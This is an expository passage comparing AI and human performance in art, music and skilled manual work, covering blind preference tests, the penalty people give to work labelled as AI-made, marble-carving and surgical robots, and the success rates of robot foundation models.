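A digital artist who tried an early version criticized *Ancient Gate*, an AI picture of a ruined gateway that Alexander particularly liked. She told him that its ornaments didn't resemble even a worn-down version of anything, and that its two columns differed for no reason. She said a human painter who doesn't know what a detail should be leaves it vague, but this picture was full of sharp details that made no sense. Her complaint resembles the trained writers' dislike of AI prose that general readers enjoyed.

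People who can recognise AI work don't always like it less. *Judging AI-generated paintings* describes an experiment in which viewers saw pairs of unlabelled paintings. They could tell AI from human work more often than chance, yet they preferred the AI paintings. In *Dual-pathway processing of AI-generated Chinese ink painting*, viewers rated AI works as more expressive and innovative than traditional ones, though according to the paper these ratings shouldn't be taken as a judgment of artistic merit.

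### Artists against a generator

*Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez‐Martin and colleagues, 2026), the most careful recent comparison with trained artists, had a different result. The researchers showed 12 abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 people without art training. Participants imagined pictures that each shape might become, then chose one to draw on paper. The researchers gave the same shapes to Stable Diffusion XL, a diffusion model, after training it further on the human drawings so that its pictures would look similar. Along with the shape, the model received a human participant's idea in one condition and only a general instruction in the other.

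The researchers had 255 people rate the experiment's 1,000 images on five qualities, including originality and likability, without telling them where the images came from. The artists scored highest. The untrained people and the model with human ideas came next, with no significant difference between them in overall creativity. The model without human ideas scored lowest, trailing the artists by more than twice as much as the untrained people did.

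This suggests that the model's main weakness was generating ideas worth drawing. The task provided unusually little guidance, whereas the people behind Alexander's AI pictures could supply ideas and pick the best results. Stable Diffusion XL was also an old model by 2026. Rondini and colleagues left out newer commercial systems because they couldn't control them in the same way. The artists averaged 25 years of age and six years of practice, so they weren't the best in the world either. When GPT-4o rated the images without examples of human ratings to guide it, its ratings showed no significant difference overall between human and AI images, which is another reason to distrust AI judges of AI art.

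Public leaderboards of picture generators don't show how AI compares with artists. Visitors see two pictures that different models made from the same request and choose one, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings. Elo predictions depend only on rating differences, so the ratings could be the same whether the models were all better than every human artist or all worse than a child. Ratings could rise for years without showing when, or whether, the models passed any human artist. Placing people on the same scale requires including human work in the comparisons.

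*Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025) compared sixteen art students with three automatic methods at choosing concepts for a picture-making program. Evaluators made 5,000 blind comparisons of the results for originality and 5,000 for harmony. The students ranked first for originality, less than one Elo point ahead of the best automatic method, but that method led them by about nine points on harmony. Neither difference was statistically significant. The program made all the pictures, so the ranking covers only the choice of concepts.

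### The effect of an "AI" label

People usually like a work less when told that AI made it. The cleanest experiments use the same works with different labels. In *Where does the bias begin?*, 65 participants saw pairs of paintings, one labeled "human" and the other "AI", although AI had made them all. The researchers swapped the labels for another group, so the paintings' quality couldn't explain an overall preference for either label.

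Chen and colleagues reviewed many experiments of this kind. They found that people like a painting less when it is labeled as AI-made, and rate it as less beautiful, profound, creative and valuable. AI labels also lower the appeal of music. The penalty appeared even in an experiment whose participants said they couldn't tell human from AI work. The evidence is less clear for fiction, since the readers in *Know Your Author* showed no significant penalty.

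People still guess whether a picture was made by a human or by AI when the label is hidden. In Alexander's test, people thought their own favourite was human-made 76.6% of the time, while others thought the same pictures were human-made 54.6% of the time. After allowing for differences between people and between pictures, Chen and colleagues estimated the gap at 22.1 percentage points. The gap was in the same direction for all 50 pictures and almost the same size for AI and human ones.

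People may enjoy a picture more because they think somebody painted it, or they may reason that anything they enjoy so much must have a human maker. Alexander's readers named a favourite after making all their guesses, so his data can't show which explanation is right. In an earlier experiment with 65 people and 60 images, the same link appeared whether participants rated a picture before or after guessing its origin.

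If the first explanation is even partly right, some of the label's effect remains in a blind preference test, and AI pictures would do better with people who never wondered about their origin. Among the readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of that group thought a human had made it, which gives some idea of how strong the effect could be.

People rate the same work lower when it is labelled as machine-made, so a machine can't remove this label penalty by improving its work. Blind tests therefore measure skill more fairly, while labelled tests better predict what people will buy. The distinction also matters for handmade objects, because their buyers often pay partly for the maker.

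### Listening tests

The most quoted figure about AI music comes from a survey that Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos in October 2025. In the survey, 9,000 adults in eight countries heard three tracks and had to say whether each was fully AI-generated, and 97% failed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), two tracks were AI rock and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

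To pass, a listener had to be right about all three tracks. Random guessing would give a pass rate of 12.5%, but only 3% of people passed. Most must therefore have shared a mistaken idea about at least one track, or declined to guess. For example, an old rock recording might have sounded odd to many of them. With only three tracks, the result may depend heavily on which ones Deezer chose, and the 97% figure makes listeners seem less capable than a larger test would.

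Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Echoes of Humanity*. They paired Suno songs that users had posted online with songs by independent artists from a collection that predates Suno. Each listener heard four pairs, two random and two chosen because the songs sounded alike. The analysis covers 308 listeners who recognised Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in a check question and didn't know any of the songs in the test.

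When listeners named one song in a random pair as the AI one, they were right 53% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics. It seems easier to compare the voices and sound of two songs in the same style. Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better than those with less than a year's experience. The same recordings can therefore pass or fail a listening test depending on how the experimenter pairs them and who listens.

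Figueiredo and colleagues also describe a preference experiment by Grötschla and others. Unlike the picture leaderboards, it compared AI output with human work, in this case songs by independent artists, and participants generally preferred the AI songs. This is good evidence that AI music can match the work of working musicians in appeal to casual listeners. But none of these listening tests included work by leading songwriters or composers, so they don't show how AI compares with the best.

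### What "the best" means in art

One possible standard is that the best artist is the one whose work people like most. Art is made for an audience, and blind choices remove the advantage of a famous name. Alexander suspects that many people dismiss AI art because it is new, low-status and easy to make, with little regard to the picture itself. His test partly supports this, since even people who said they loathed AI art often chose it. This standard has been tested far more than the others, and AI pictures have done well on it with ordinary viewers.

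Lantz, in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, discusses the obvious reply that most AI pictures are kitsch and people like kitsch. Popularity and critical opinion can differ widely, as when Stereogum's writer called "Rubberz" "genuinely terrible" while reporting its success on the Hot 100. If popularity were the only standard, we would also have to rank many bestselling human works above those that artists most admire, which few people who care about art would accept.

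A second standard is the esteem of other professionals. They know how hard something is to do and what has been done before, and they notice faults such as those in *Ancient Gate*. In the fiction experiments, trained readers agreed with one another much more than general readers did. Simon and Newell used this kind of standard in 1957 when they predicted that a machine would write music that critics accepted as valuable.

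Professionals make mistakes too. In *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art*, Sumner points out that Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers fooled the art experts of their day, although they now look inferior even to weak Vermeers. He concludes that a work can pass for a master's without being nearly as good. The forgeries also suggest that a single jury isn't enough, since critics later saw the difference more clearly.

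The Colorado and Sony prizes are only partial evidence of professional esteem, because neither jury compared the AI picture with the work of leading artists. Some honours exclude AI work whatever its quality. Music Times notes that a work with no human contribution can't win a Grammy, the American record industry's main award. None of the experiments above ran a proper test, in which leading painters or composers would judge new work by their peers and by AI without knowing which was which, then judge it again some years later.

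Others would say the greatest artists are those who change what other people make. The standard example is Marcel Duchamp's urinal, which a New York exhibition rejected in 1917. In a 2004 survey, art professionals named it the most influential artwork of the twentieth century. It could never have won a blind preference test, because it looked like any other urinal of the same model. Its importance came from who put it forward, when and why, which a blind test hides.

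Alexander suggests, with some irony, that by this standard OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, is the greatest artist of the twenty-first century. The joke depends on an ambiguity about influence, since a tool can change what artists do, as photography did, without having produced a single influential picture. To show that AI matched the best artists in this sense, one would need to find human artists who adopted, for its own sake, a style or idea that first appeared in AI work.

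Generators could originate a style, though this may seem unlikely because they learn by imitating existing pictures. Alexander says he has never seen a human make anything quite like one AI picture of a strange bird. Blind tests can't measure whether other artists will want to paint such birds, and it may take decades to find out.

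## Machines in skilled handwork, 1961 to 2022

### From Unimate to computer-controlled milling

Carving a panel, unlike making a song or a digital picture, requires something to hold and move a tool. Factory robots could do this decades before AI programs could write or paint well. In 1961 General Motors installed a Unimate, the first successful type of industrial robot, at its plant in Trenton, New Jersey. The robot unloaded a die-casting press, which forms parts from molten metal, according to The Henry Ford's *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*. Assembly Magazine reports that the plant made door handles, gearshift knobs and other car fittings, and that the robot followed step-by-step commands stored on a magnetic drum.

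Unimate was imprecise by a craftsman's standards. Inventors Digest's *Time Tested Robot Brothers* gives the robot's positioning accuracy as 50 thousandths of an inch, or about 1.3 mm, which would leave visible gaps in a wooden joint. But it could repeat the same movements beside red-hot metal all day, as long as each part was in its programmed position. Its manufacturer, Unimation, later built robots that welded car bodies, sprayed paint and applied adhesive.

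Computer-controlled milling machines added precision. A program works out a path from a digital model and moves a spinning cutter along it, often to within a few hundredths of a millimetre. Few people could cut metal that accurately by hand even once. But people still have to prepare the work, as they do for the router that carves panels.

### Why handwork looked harder than chess

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox. Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* gives the example that most people can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily mark every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the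 1950s but didn't match people at marking the cats until the 2010s.

Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving but very little time to improve arithmetic, so the older skills are probably much more sophisticated than they feel. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) compares calculation to little ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. People have to concentrate intensely to calm the water, whereas a machine can make the same ripples in a shallow pan.

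If he was right, much of the difficulty of carving lies in abilities that carvers share with most other adults, such as seeing a surface, gripping a tool and feeling it slip. Evolution didn't select for the extra skill of a master carver, so this explanation gives no reason to expect machines to be especially slow in going from competent to excellent work.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, had identified a different obstacle in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), writing that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face without being able to say how. A joiner may sense that a chisel is about to split the wood but be unable to describe the warning signs. Programmers can't turn knowledge into step-by-step commands if the expert can't state it. The early Go programmers had this problem when they tried to write down what good players know. AlphaGo avoided this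 problem by learning, which suggests that tacit knowledge is a bigger obstacle to writing instructions than to learning from examples or practice.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox. He argues that nobody has tested it, that it reflects which problems AI researchers think are worth working on, and that it can't predict which problems will be hard. He calls the evolutionary explanation "highly dubious". The choice of problems could create the pattern because researchers have little reason to study tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and they tend to avoid tasks that look hopeless for both. The remaining tasks are mostly ones where people and machines differ. Wikipedia's *Moravec's paradox* quotes a 1983 chapter in which Allen Newell, Simon's co-author, called a similar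 idea a myth.

Neglect probably explains part of the gap. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* reports that fewer people work on robotics than on AI and that investors put less money into it. But manufacturers had been buying robots since 1961 and would have gained a lot from machines that could handle loose or irregular parts, so lack of interest can't be the whole explanation. Narayanan's point about prediction is stronger. Forecasters couldn't have used Moravec's paradox in 1988 to predict when computers would learn to find cats in photographs, and they can't use it now to predict when machines will match the best violin makers.

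### Carving marble

Filippo Tincolini, a sculptor in Carrara, Italy, bought a robot made for car assembly lines and taught himself to use it on stone. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Robots Replace Michelangelo?* describes the method his company, Litix (formerly Robotor), developed from this work. Software turns a scan of an artist's model into a path for a robot arm, which cuts the marble with a spinning diamond-coated tool and switches to finer tools as the figure emerges.

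Carrara's sculptors had used electric grinders and pneumatic chisels for decades, but some worked only by hand. Enzo Pasquini, who was 83 when the magazine visited, had always used hammers, chisels, rasps and calipers from start to finish, mainly to make other artists' sculptures. The robot removes most of the stone. For Tincolini's *Flowered Slave*, based on scans of a Michelangelo statue, it cut a block of more than 770 pounds down to about 300 in four days. This left a surface like a contour map, and artisans spent another 20 days finishing it by hand.

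Hand finishing took 20 of the 24 days for *Flowered Slave*, a much larger share than the company's claims suggest. In Bubola's *'We don't need another Michelangelo'*, a New York Times report from 2021, Giacomo Massari, the company's other founder, put the human touch at 1% of the work, though he also called it essential. He told The Next Web (2023) that robots need a tenth of the time of traditional methods, excluding the finishing. On that basis, the four days of robot work would have taken 40 by hand. With the same 20 days of finishing, the whole job would have taken 60 days, so the robot made it two and a half times as fast.

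Massari also compares the five years Antonio Canova spent on *Psyche Revived by Cupid's Kiss* with the 270 hours his robot took to copy it, but Canova had to invent the figures.

The robots also make mistakes. While copying an ancient *Sleeping Hermaphrodite*, one dug a deep crack from the forehead to the knee. In 2021 a dozen sculptors were refining the robots' statues and repairing faults, and one of them predicted that machines would do everything within three or four years. At the end of 2023 even the company's owners didn't claim that robots could match the finest handwork, although one museum had chosen to show a robot's copy of a Canova without any hand finishing. Well-known artists such as Jeff Koons have used the robots. This shows that the results satisfy demanding customers, but it is weaker evidence than a blind comparison with hand carving.

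### Assembling a chair frame

In *Can robots assemble an IKEA chair?* (2018), Suárez-Ruiz, Zhou and Pham scattered the parts of a shop-bought chair kit around two industrial robot arms. Locating the parts was harder than in carving, where a robot works on one block in a known position. The arms, which had simple grippers, force sensors and a 3D camera, put the frame together in 20 minutes and 19 seconds. They took 3 seconds to find the parts, over 11 minutes to plan the movements and almost 9 minutes to carry them out.

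The frame needed 28 tight-fitting pins. The camera couldn't guide a pin exactly into its hole, so the robot pressed the pin lightly against the wood and slid it in a widening spiral. When the resistance disappeared, the pin was over the hole and the robot pushed it in. All 28 insertions succeeded, but this is a small sample. A robot that succeeded 90% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting 28 in a row.

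Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues wrote the sequence of steps into the program themselves, so the robot did not decide what to do next. They say this took "considerable engineering effort", and NTU Singapore (2018) says the project took three years. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Continue Attempting to Master Ikea Furniture Assembly* described the chair as "autonomously(ish)" assembled. The robot succeeded if the parts went together, a standard that many first-time customers also meet. Cutting joints that fit is the harder part of a chair maker's work, and the factory had already done it.

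### Laying bricks and sewing cloth

Construction Robotics, an American company, first used its Semi-Automated Mason (SAM) on a real building site in October 2013. According to NSPE (2014), the robot picks up a brick, holds it while a dispenser applies mortar, and sets it in place using digital drawings and laser sensors.

Estimates of the bricklaying robot SAM's speed vary with the date and the unit. IBTimes UK's *Bricklaying robot SAM works four times faster* gives 800 to 1,200 bricks a day for an early version that cost $500,000. Masonry Magazine's *Lay It Again, SAM* (2015) gives about 230 an hour, compared with 300 to 500 a day for a typical mason. After an upgrade, the rate rose to 350 an hour. In ASME's *Safety and Efficiency, Brick by Brick*, Scott Peters, head of the company that makes SAM, says the robot can lay as many bricks in an hour as a mason lays in a day.

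The robot works with a crew of three, so the gain is smaller than the eightfold increase those figures suggest. ForConstructionPros' *Robotic Masons Production Rate More Than Doubles with Retooling* lists a mason to operate it, a helper to load bricks and mortar, and a second mason to fasten wall ties, remove excess mortar and lay the bricks at corners and other awkward places. It puts the upgraded machine's output at two to three times that of a pair of masons. The masons also monitor the quality of the wall and finish the joints, so they still do most of the work that calls for judgement.

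Sewing has been divided between people and machines for much longer. A sewing machine makes even stitches far faster than a person can by hand, but an operator usually picks up the pieces, lines up their edges and steers them past the needle. Cloth stretches, folds and slides, so a robot can't work out exactly where an edge will be from a drawing. Factories automated jobs such as buttonholes, where a clamp can hold the cloth flat. In other jobs, the pieces can slip out of line, and inspectors will then reject the shirt even if the stitches are perfect.

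### Stitching an intestine

Surgeons have to sew tissue that is soft, wet and moving. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) used the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) to join two ends of intestine through small openings in the body. One arm held a suturing tool and another held a camera that tracked markers on the tissue. A neural network detected pauses in the breathing movement, and the robot then proposed two plans for the stitches.

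An operator chose a plan. STAR placed a stitch, waited for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulled the stitch tight. It then scanned the tissue again. If the tissue had moved more than 3 mm from the plan, STAR requested approval to make a new plan. When a stitch missed, the operator corrected the position and repeated the stitch.

The researchers compared STAR with four surgeons on artificial bowel that moved as if the patient were breathing. The surgeons worked with ordinary instruments and with the da Vinci system, a robot that the surgeon controls throughout:

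| Measure | Surgeons, ordinary instruments | Surgeons, da Vinci | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle corrections per stitch | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Average gap between stitches | 2.28 mm | 1.58 mm | 3.05 mm |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 1.04 mm | 0.65 mm | 0.80 mm |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average | 45% | 41% | 26% |
| Average time | 51 minutes | 32 minutes | 55 minutes |

Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR was more consistent than the surgeons, but this depends on the measure. They divided the variation by the average gap, which favours STAR because its stitches were further apart. In millimetres, surgeons using the da Vinci varied their spacing less than STAR did. The researchers defend their measure by arguing that smaller gaps naturally vary less. STAR also had a fixed target gap of 3 mm, while the surgeons were told only to sew as they would in a patient.

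STAR placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt on artificial bowel, compared with 58% for the team's earlier system in open surgery. In four live pigs the figure fell to 66%, even though the operator had to approve each firing of the needle. A surgeon operating on a fifth pig placed 57% correctly at the first attempt and finished in 26 minutes, compared with an average of 62 minutes for STAR. A week later, the surgeon's join and two of STAR's withstood the maximum test pressure. STAR's other two failed at a fifth of that pressure or less.

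Axel Krieger, the senior author, said in Robotics 24/7's *Johns Hopkins STAR Performs First Robotic Laparascopic Surgery Without Human Guidance* that STAR had produced "significantly better results than humans performing the same procedure" in the four animals. The human comparison was one operation by one surgeon, which can't support that claim. The results in the pigs show that supervised robotic stitching was feasible in living tissue. The surgeon also needed many corrections, but could notice and repair the errors without help, whereas STAR needed a person to do so.

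### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

The chair robot and STAR planned their movements with methods that engineers had programmed. OpenAI instead had a robot learn to move by practising in simulation, and in 2019 produced the first widely known example of a humanlike hand using skills learned this way to handle a complex object. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a five-fingered hand that turned the faces of the puzzle without a second hand to hold it. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the hand's task was purely physical.

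A neural network sent commands to the finger joints about 12 times a second. It learned only in simulation, by trial and error. It earned 5 points for completing a turn of a face or of the whole cube, lost 20 for dropping the cube, and received small rewards for getting closer to the goal. Over several months it accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

No simulation matches a real hand exactly, and a network can learn to rely on its errors. The team's solution was to vary the simulation automatically:

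1. Start with one simulated hand and cube, based on measurements of the real equipment.
2. Set one property, such as friction or the size of the cube, to the edge of its permitted range and test the network there.
3. Widen the range if the network does well, and narrow it if it does badly.
4. Train on random combinations from within the ranges, and repeat.

By the end of training, the cube's width varied from 4.9 to 6.6 cm and gravity from about 60% to 140% of its normal strength. No fixed set of movements would work in all these conditions, so the network had to use its memory of the last few seconds to adapt. In simulated tests, it turned the whole cube over about 1.6 seconds faster after it had done so several times.

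On an easier task, turning a plain block, automatic variation in training improved results mainly on the real hand. A network trained with hand-picked variations averaged 42.5 successes in a row in simulation, out of a maximum of 50, but only 2.7 on the real hand. The best network trained with automatic variation averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32.0 on the real hand.

The cube itself was much harder. A full test needed 43 successful moves, and the best system completed it in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. It relied on sensors inside a modified cube to measure the angles of the faces. When it used only cameras instead, it got halfway twice and never finished. The scramble was almost as long as any can be, so most others would have been somewhat easier.

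If every move were equally risky, a 20% chance of completing all 43 would mean about 96% reliability per move. To finish 99% of the time, the hand could fail on only about one move in 4,300. It often turned back a face it had rotated by mistake, or changed its grip when stuck, and it could still make several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied some of its fingers together. A woodworker cannot undo a wrong cut the way the hand could turn back a face.

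### Physical skill in 2022

By 2022 machines were far better than people at repeating a known movement accurately, and they could do some of the hardest physical labour in stone carving and bricklaying. Most of this work was Pye's workmanship of certainty, in which people settle the result before production starts. The chair robot's search for a hole, STAR's new plans and the hand's changes of grip were closer to the workmanship of risk, because the machine adjusted its actions to what it found. But engineers had prepared each system for one narrow task, and none could have done another's without extensive new work. Robot foundation models were a later attempt to remove that limitation.

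By 2022, no robot had shown all-round manual ability comparable to that of a ten-year-old, who can sort bricks, thread a needle, push a dowel into a hole and pick up a dropped puzzle in one afternoon without an engineer's help. Carpentry and instrument making therefore had no equivalent of the 1957 chess program, which could play a whole game at a beginner's level and gave forecasters a starting point for measuring progress.

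## Robots that learn manual skills, 2022 to 2026

### How a robot foundation model works

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Developers train it on data from many tasks, and often many robots, and hope it can do new manual jobs with little or no extra training.

In April 2022 Google researchers released SayCan, a system in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* explains that the language model couldn't move the robot, so other software had to carry out each step, and that producing the movements turned out to be harder than planning the steps.

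Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, combined knowledge from the internet with movements learned from robot demonstrations. The researchers took a language model that could also process images and trained it further on 130,000 demonstrations, until it could produce positions and rotations for a robot's gripper. In a test described in Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, they put a can of Coca-Cola near photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although she had never appeared in its robot data, because the model had learned her name from the internet.

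The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and could issue only one to three commands a second. Later models are smaller and faster. The American company Physical Intelligence released one with about five billion parameters in April 2026, and Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, explain how it works:

1. Cameras photograph the scene, and sensors measure the position of each of the robot's joints.
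2. The model receives this information, some recent history and an instruction such as "open the fridge door".
3. A network of about four billion parameters, which has already learned to connect pictures with words, processes it all.
4. A smaller network of 860 million parameters produces a "chunk", a short series of commands for the joints or gripper.
5. The robot carries out the chunk, or often only the first part of it, and the cycle starts again with new images.

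Robots often discard the end of a planned chunk of movement because it depends on old images. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, needed 73 milliseconds to plan one second of movement. A robot that used half of each plan would get a new one about twice a second. If its tool slipped just after the cameras took their pictures, the robot might not correct the slip for more than half a second, which may be too long for work with a chisel.

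Training adjusts the network to raise the average, over many recorded movements, of

log π(a_t, …, a_{t+H} | o_{t−T}, …, o_t, C)

where o stands for the images and joint positions up to time t, C for the instruction and other context, a for the commands the robot actually received over the next H steps, and π for the probability the network gives to those commands. Apart from an approximation that makes the calculation practical, this is how language models learn, with movements in place of words.

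There is usually more than one good way to make a movement. If a cup is in the way, and half the demonstrations pass 10 cm to the left of it and half 10 cm to the right, a network that learned the average path would knock the cup over. The smaller network avoids this by starting with random numbers and gradually turning them into commands, much as a picture generator turns noise into a picture. Some random starts lead to the left-hand path and others to the right-hand one.

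A model can also blend good and bad demonstrations, so Physical Intelligence labels its recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The model can then learn from clumsy or failed attempts, and the operator asks for speed and top quality when it controls a robot. Another network can give the model a picture of how the scene should look after the next step. The picture can show details that the written instruction leaves out, such as how to grip the fridge door's handle.

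### Demonstrations, practice and simulation

Robots learn most of these skills by imitation. A person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the images and commands. In Go, a network that predicted professionals' moves well was not the strongest player, and imitation has the same drawback in robotics. Remote control also slows down the people being copied.

Robots can improve on the demonstrations they learn from by practising with rewards. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced π\*0.6, a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts at real tasks to make it faster and more reliable. The company then used recordings of that practice to train π0.7. Its announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports that the new model equalled or beat specialist models trained through practice at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes.

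Practice on physical robots is slow, partly because somebody usually has to put everything back after each attempt. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that the startup Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots. At that rate, it would take about 126 years to run 4.9 million trials, the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. The models tested were slow, so faster models could practise more, but not thousands of times more on the same robots.

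A simulated robot can practise much faster than a real one and never breaks anything. OpenAI trained its cube-turning hand in simulation, and the startup Eka does the same with what it calls a vision-force-action model. BGR's *This New Robot Could Be The Next Step In Replacing Humans* says that Eka's simulations include mass and inertia, so that the model learns how forces affect the things it handles. Force is useful because a gripper that closes until it feels light resistance can hold strawberries of different sizes, whereas one that always closes to 30 mm will crush a 35 mm strawberry and drop a 25 mm one.

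In company videos, Eka's touch-sensing gripper screwed in light bulbs and took a strawberry from a person's palm. A Wired reporter watched it pick up keys and sort scattered chicken nuggets into containers on a moving belt, sometimes after a few failed grabs. BGR gives no success rates, and the company hasn't explained how it gets skills learned in simulation to work on a real robot.

### Running and jumping

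Simulation has worked best for athletic skills. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres faster than the human world record. But the robots in that race couldn't stop as a runner would, so they ran into a barrier, and one caught fire.

An Economist article in the Hindustan Times explains such feats with what Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot can rehearse a routine in simulation a huge number of times in seconds. If the simulation closely matches reality, the robot then performs the routine superbly, but as if blindfolded, so it falls over when it meets an unexpected kerb or a small child.

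A running track is easy to simulate because the ground is flat and nearly uniform, engineers can measure the robot's weight and motors, and a stopwatch gives an exact reward. Surfaces can still cause surprises, though. A Fauna Robotics robot walked well on almost everything until it tripped on an unusually rough carpet.

Handling objects is much harder to simulate because the program needs the right weight and friction for everything the robot touches, and must calculate what happens at each point of contact. Small errors also matter more. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, notes that a robot can be 10 cm off course when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass. A simulation for training robots to carve would have to reproduce how a particular board splits along its grain.

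A sprint record is therefore weak evidence about handwork, even though sprinting is a physical skill in which a machine has beaten the best human. Commercial use of humanoid robots reflects the same gap. The research firm Counterpoint found that more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting data.

### Folding, tidying and sorting

Developers have published far more videos than success rates. The videos show that a robot can do a task at least once, but not how often it succeeds. In June 2025 the startup Generalist showed two robot arms sorting screws, taking apart Lego and folding boxes. According to ZDNet Korea's *[영상] 사람처럼 일하는 로봇…100Hz 동작 제어*, the arms received 100 commands a second and went straight back to work when people deliberately disturbed them. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in 2026, controls a humanoid's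 legs, body and hands with a single model. In *Gemini Robotics Released One Policy From Feet to Fingertips*, topicqueue describes the humanoid walking to a table, picking up a watering can and placing it on a shelf.

Rivière and Denain collected the success rates available in February 2026. Later ones come from The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, from Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, and from the papers on two research models, *RxBrain* (2026) and *LM-X* (2026). A dash means that the source gives no figure:

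| Task | Developer or model | Trials | Success | Speed relative to a person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | DYNA | over 850 | 99.4% | about 60% | Rivière and Denain |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence | – | 95% | about 20% on simple items | Rivière and Denain |
| Folding harder items such as jeans | Physical Intelligence | – | 75% | 10% or less for jeans | Rivière and Denain |
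| Sorting packages for an hour | Figure | – | 95% | about 25% | Rivière and Denain |
| Folding T-shirts on an unfamiliar robot | Physical Intelligence | – | 80% | – | The Decoder |
| Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | Figure | – | 56% | – | Market Business News |
| Setting a table | *RxBrain* | 100 | 97% | – | *RxBrain* |
| Picking up rubbish | *RxBrain* | 100 | 68% | – | *RxBrain* |
| Seven tasks, including folding cloth and precise insertion | *LM-X* | 140 | 73.5% | – | *LM-X* |

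The developers chose the tasks and reported all these success rates themselves. The speeds are also rough. DYNA's robot folded a napkin about every 100 seconds. If that was 60% of human speed, a person would need about a minute per napkin, which seems slow unless the fold was elaborate.

Robots succeed most often with uniform items in familiar places. DYNA's robots have folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients, and 99% passed the quality check. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots are over 99% reliable at picking varied goods. At a BMW factory in 2025, a humanoid robot from Figure placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, or about one every 50 seconds of operation. These robots do useful work, but the companies using them choose what they handle and where.

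Figure's test in 30 homes is more informative about general ability. The robots had practised tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, but never in those homes, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job. If a job had ten equally difficult steps, a robot that got each step right about 94% of the time would have a 56% chance of finishing it. An otherwise identical model that hadn't learned from Figure's recordings of people doing ordinary things completed only 9% of the trials, so the recordings evidently helped a great deal.

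Physical Intelligence tested its model on a robot with two heavy industrial arms, for which it had no laundry data. The model folded T-shirts as reliably as expert remote operators did on their first attempt with those arms. The operators had an average of 375 hours of experience, but the comparison measures skill at controlling an awkward machine. People who fold T-shirts by hand succeed almost every time.

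The model could also combine parts of different skills. When told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made false starts and did part of the job. It did much better with step-by-step spoken guidance, and after further training on that guidance it could do the job without help. The company searched its own robot data for anything similar and found only two recordings, both of a robot closing an air fryer. In August 2026 Generalist and another startup, Skild, each showed a model that could copy a new task after one human demonstration.

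### Independent tests

Robots perform less well in outside tests. PhAIL, a public leaderboard for real robots, measures how fast they move a batch of items. *Introducing PhAIL* reports that in the first results, from March 2026, people moved 1,331 items an hour by hand and 330 when they operated the robot remotely. The best model, Physical Intelligence's older π0.5, moved 64 an hour and needed help every four minutes.

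Both the robot and the model slowed the work. People took four times as long using the robot as using their hands, and with a model controlling it, the robot took five times as long as with a person. A model that copied the operators perfectly would still have worked at a quarter of the speed of human hands. To exceed that speed, the robot would need better hardware or practice beyond the demonstrations.

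Most tests are also too small to rank models with similar success rates. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at each of four tasks on a cheap robot arm. One small foundation model averaged 32.5%, and a simpler network without such broad training averaged 33.75%, a difference of one success in 80 attempts. A model that succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts at one task could have a true success rate from about 48% to 85%.

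The choice of tasks matters even more. All the models in that comparison moved a pen successfully at least 70% of the time, but none sorted objects of chosen colours more than 10% of the time. Both tasks involve picking things up and putting them down, so a forecaster who saw only the pen results would have badly overestimated these models.

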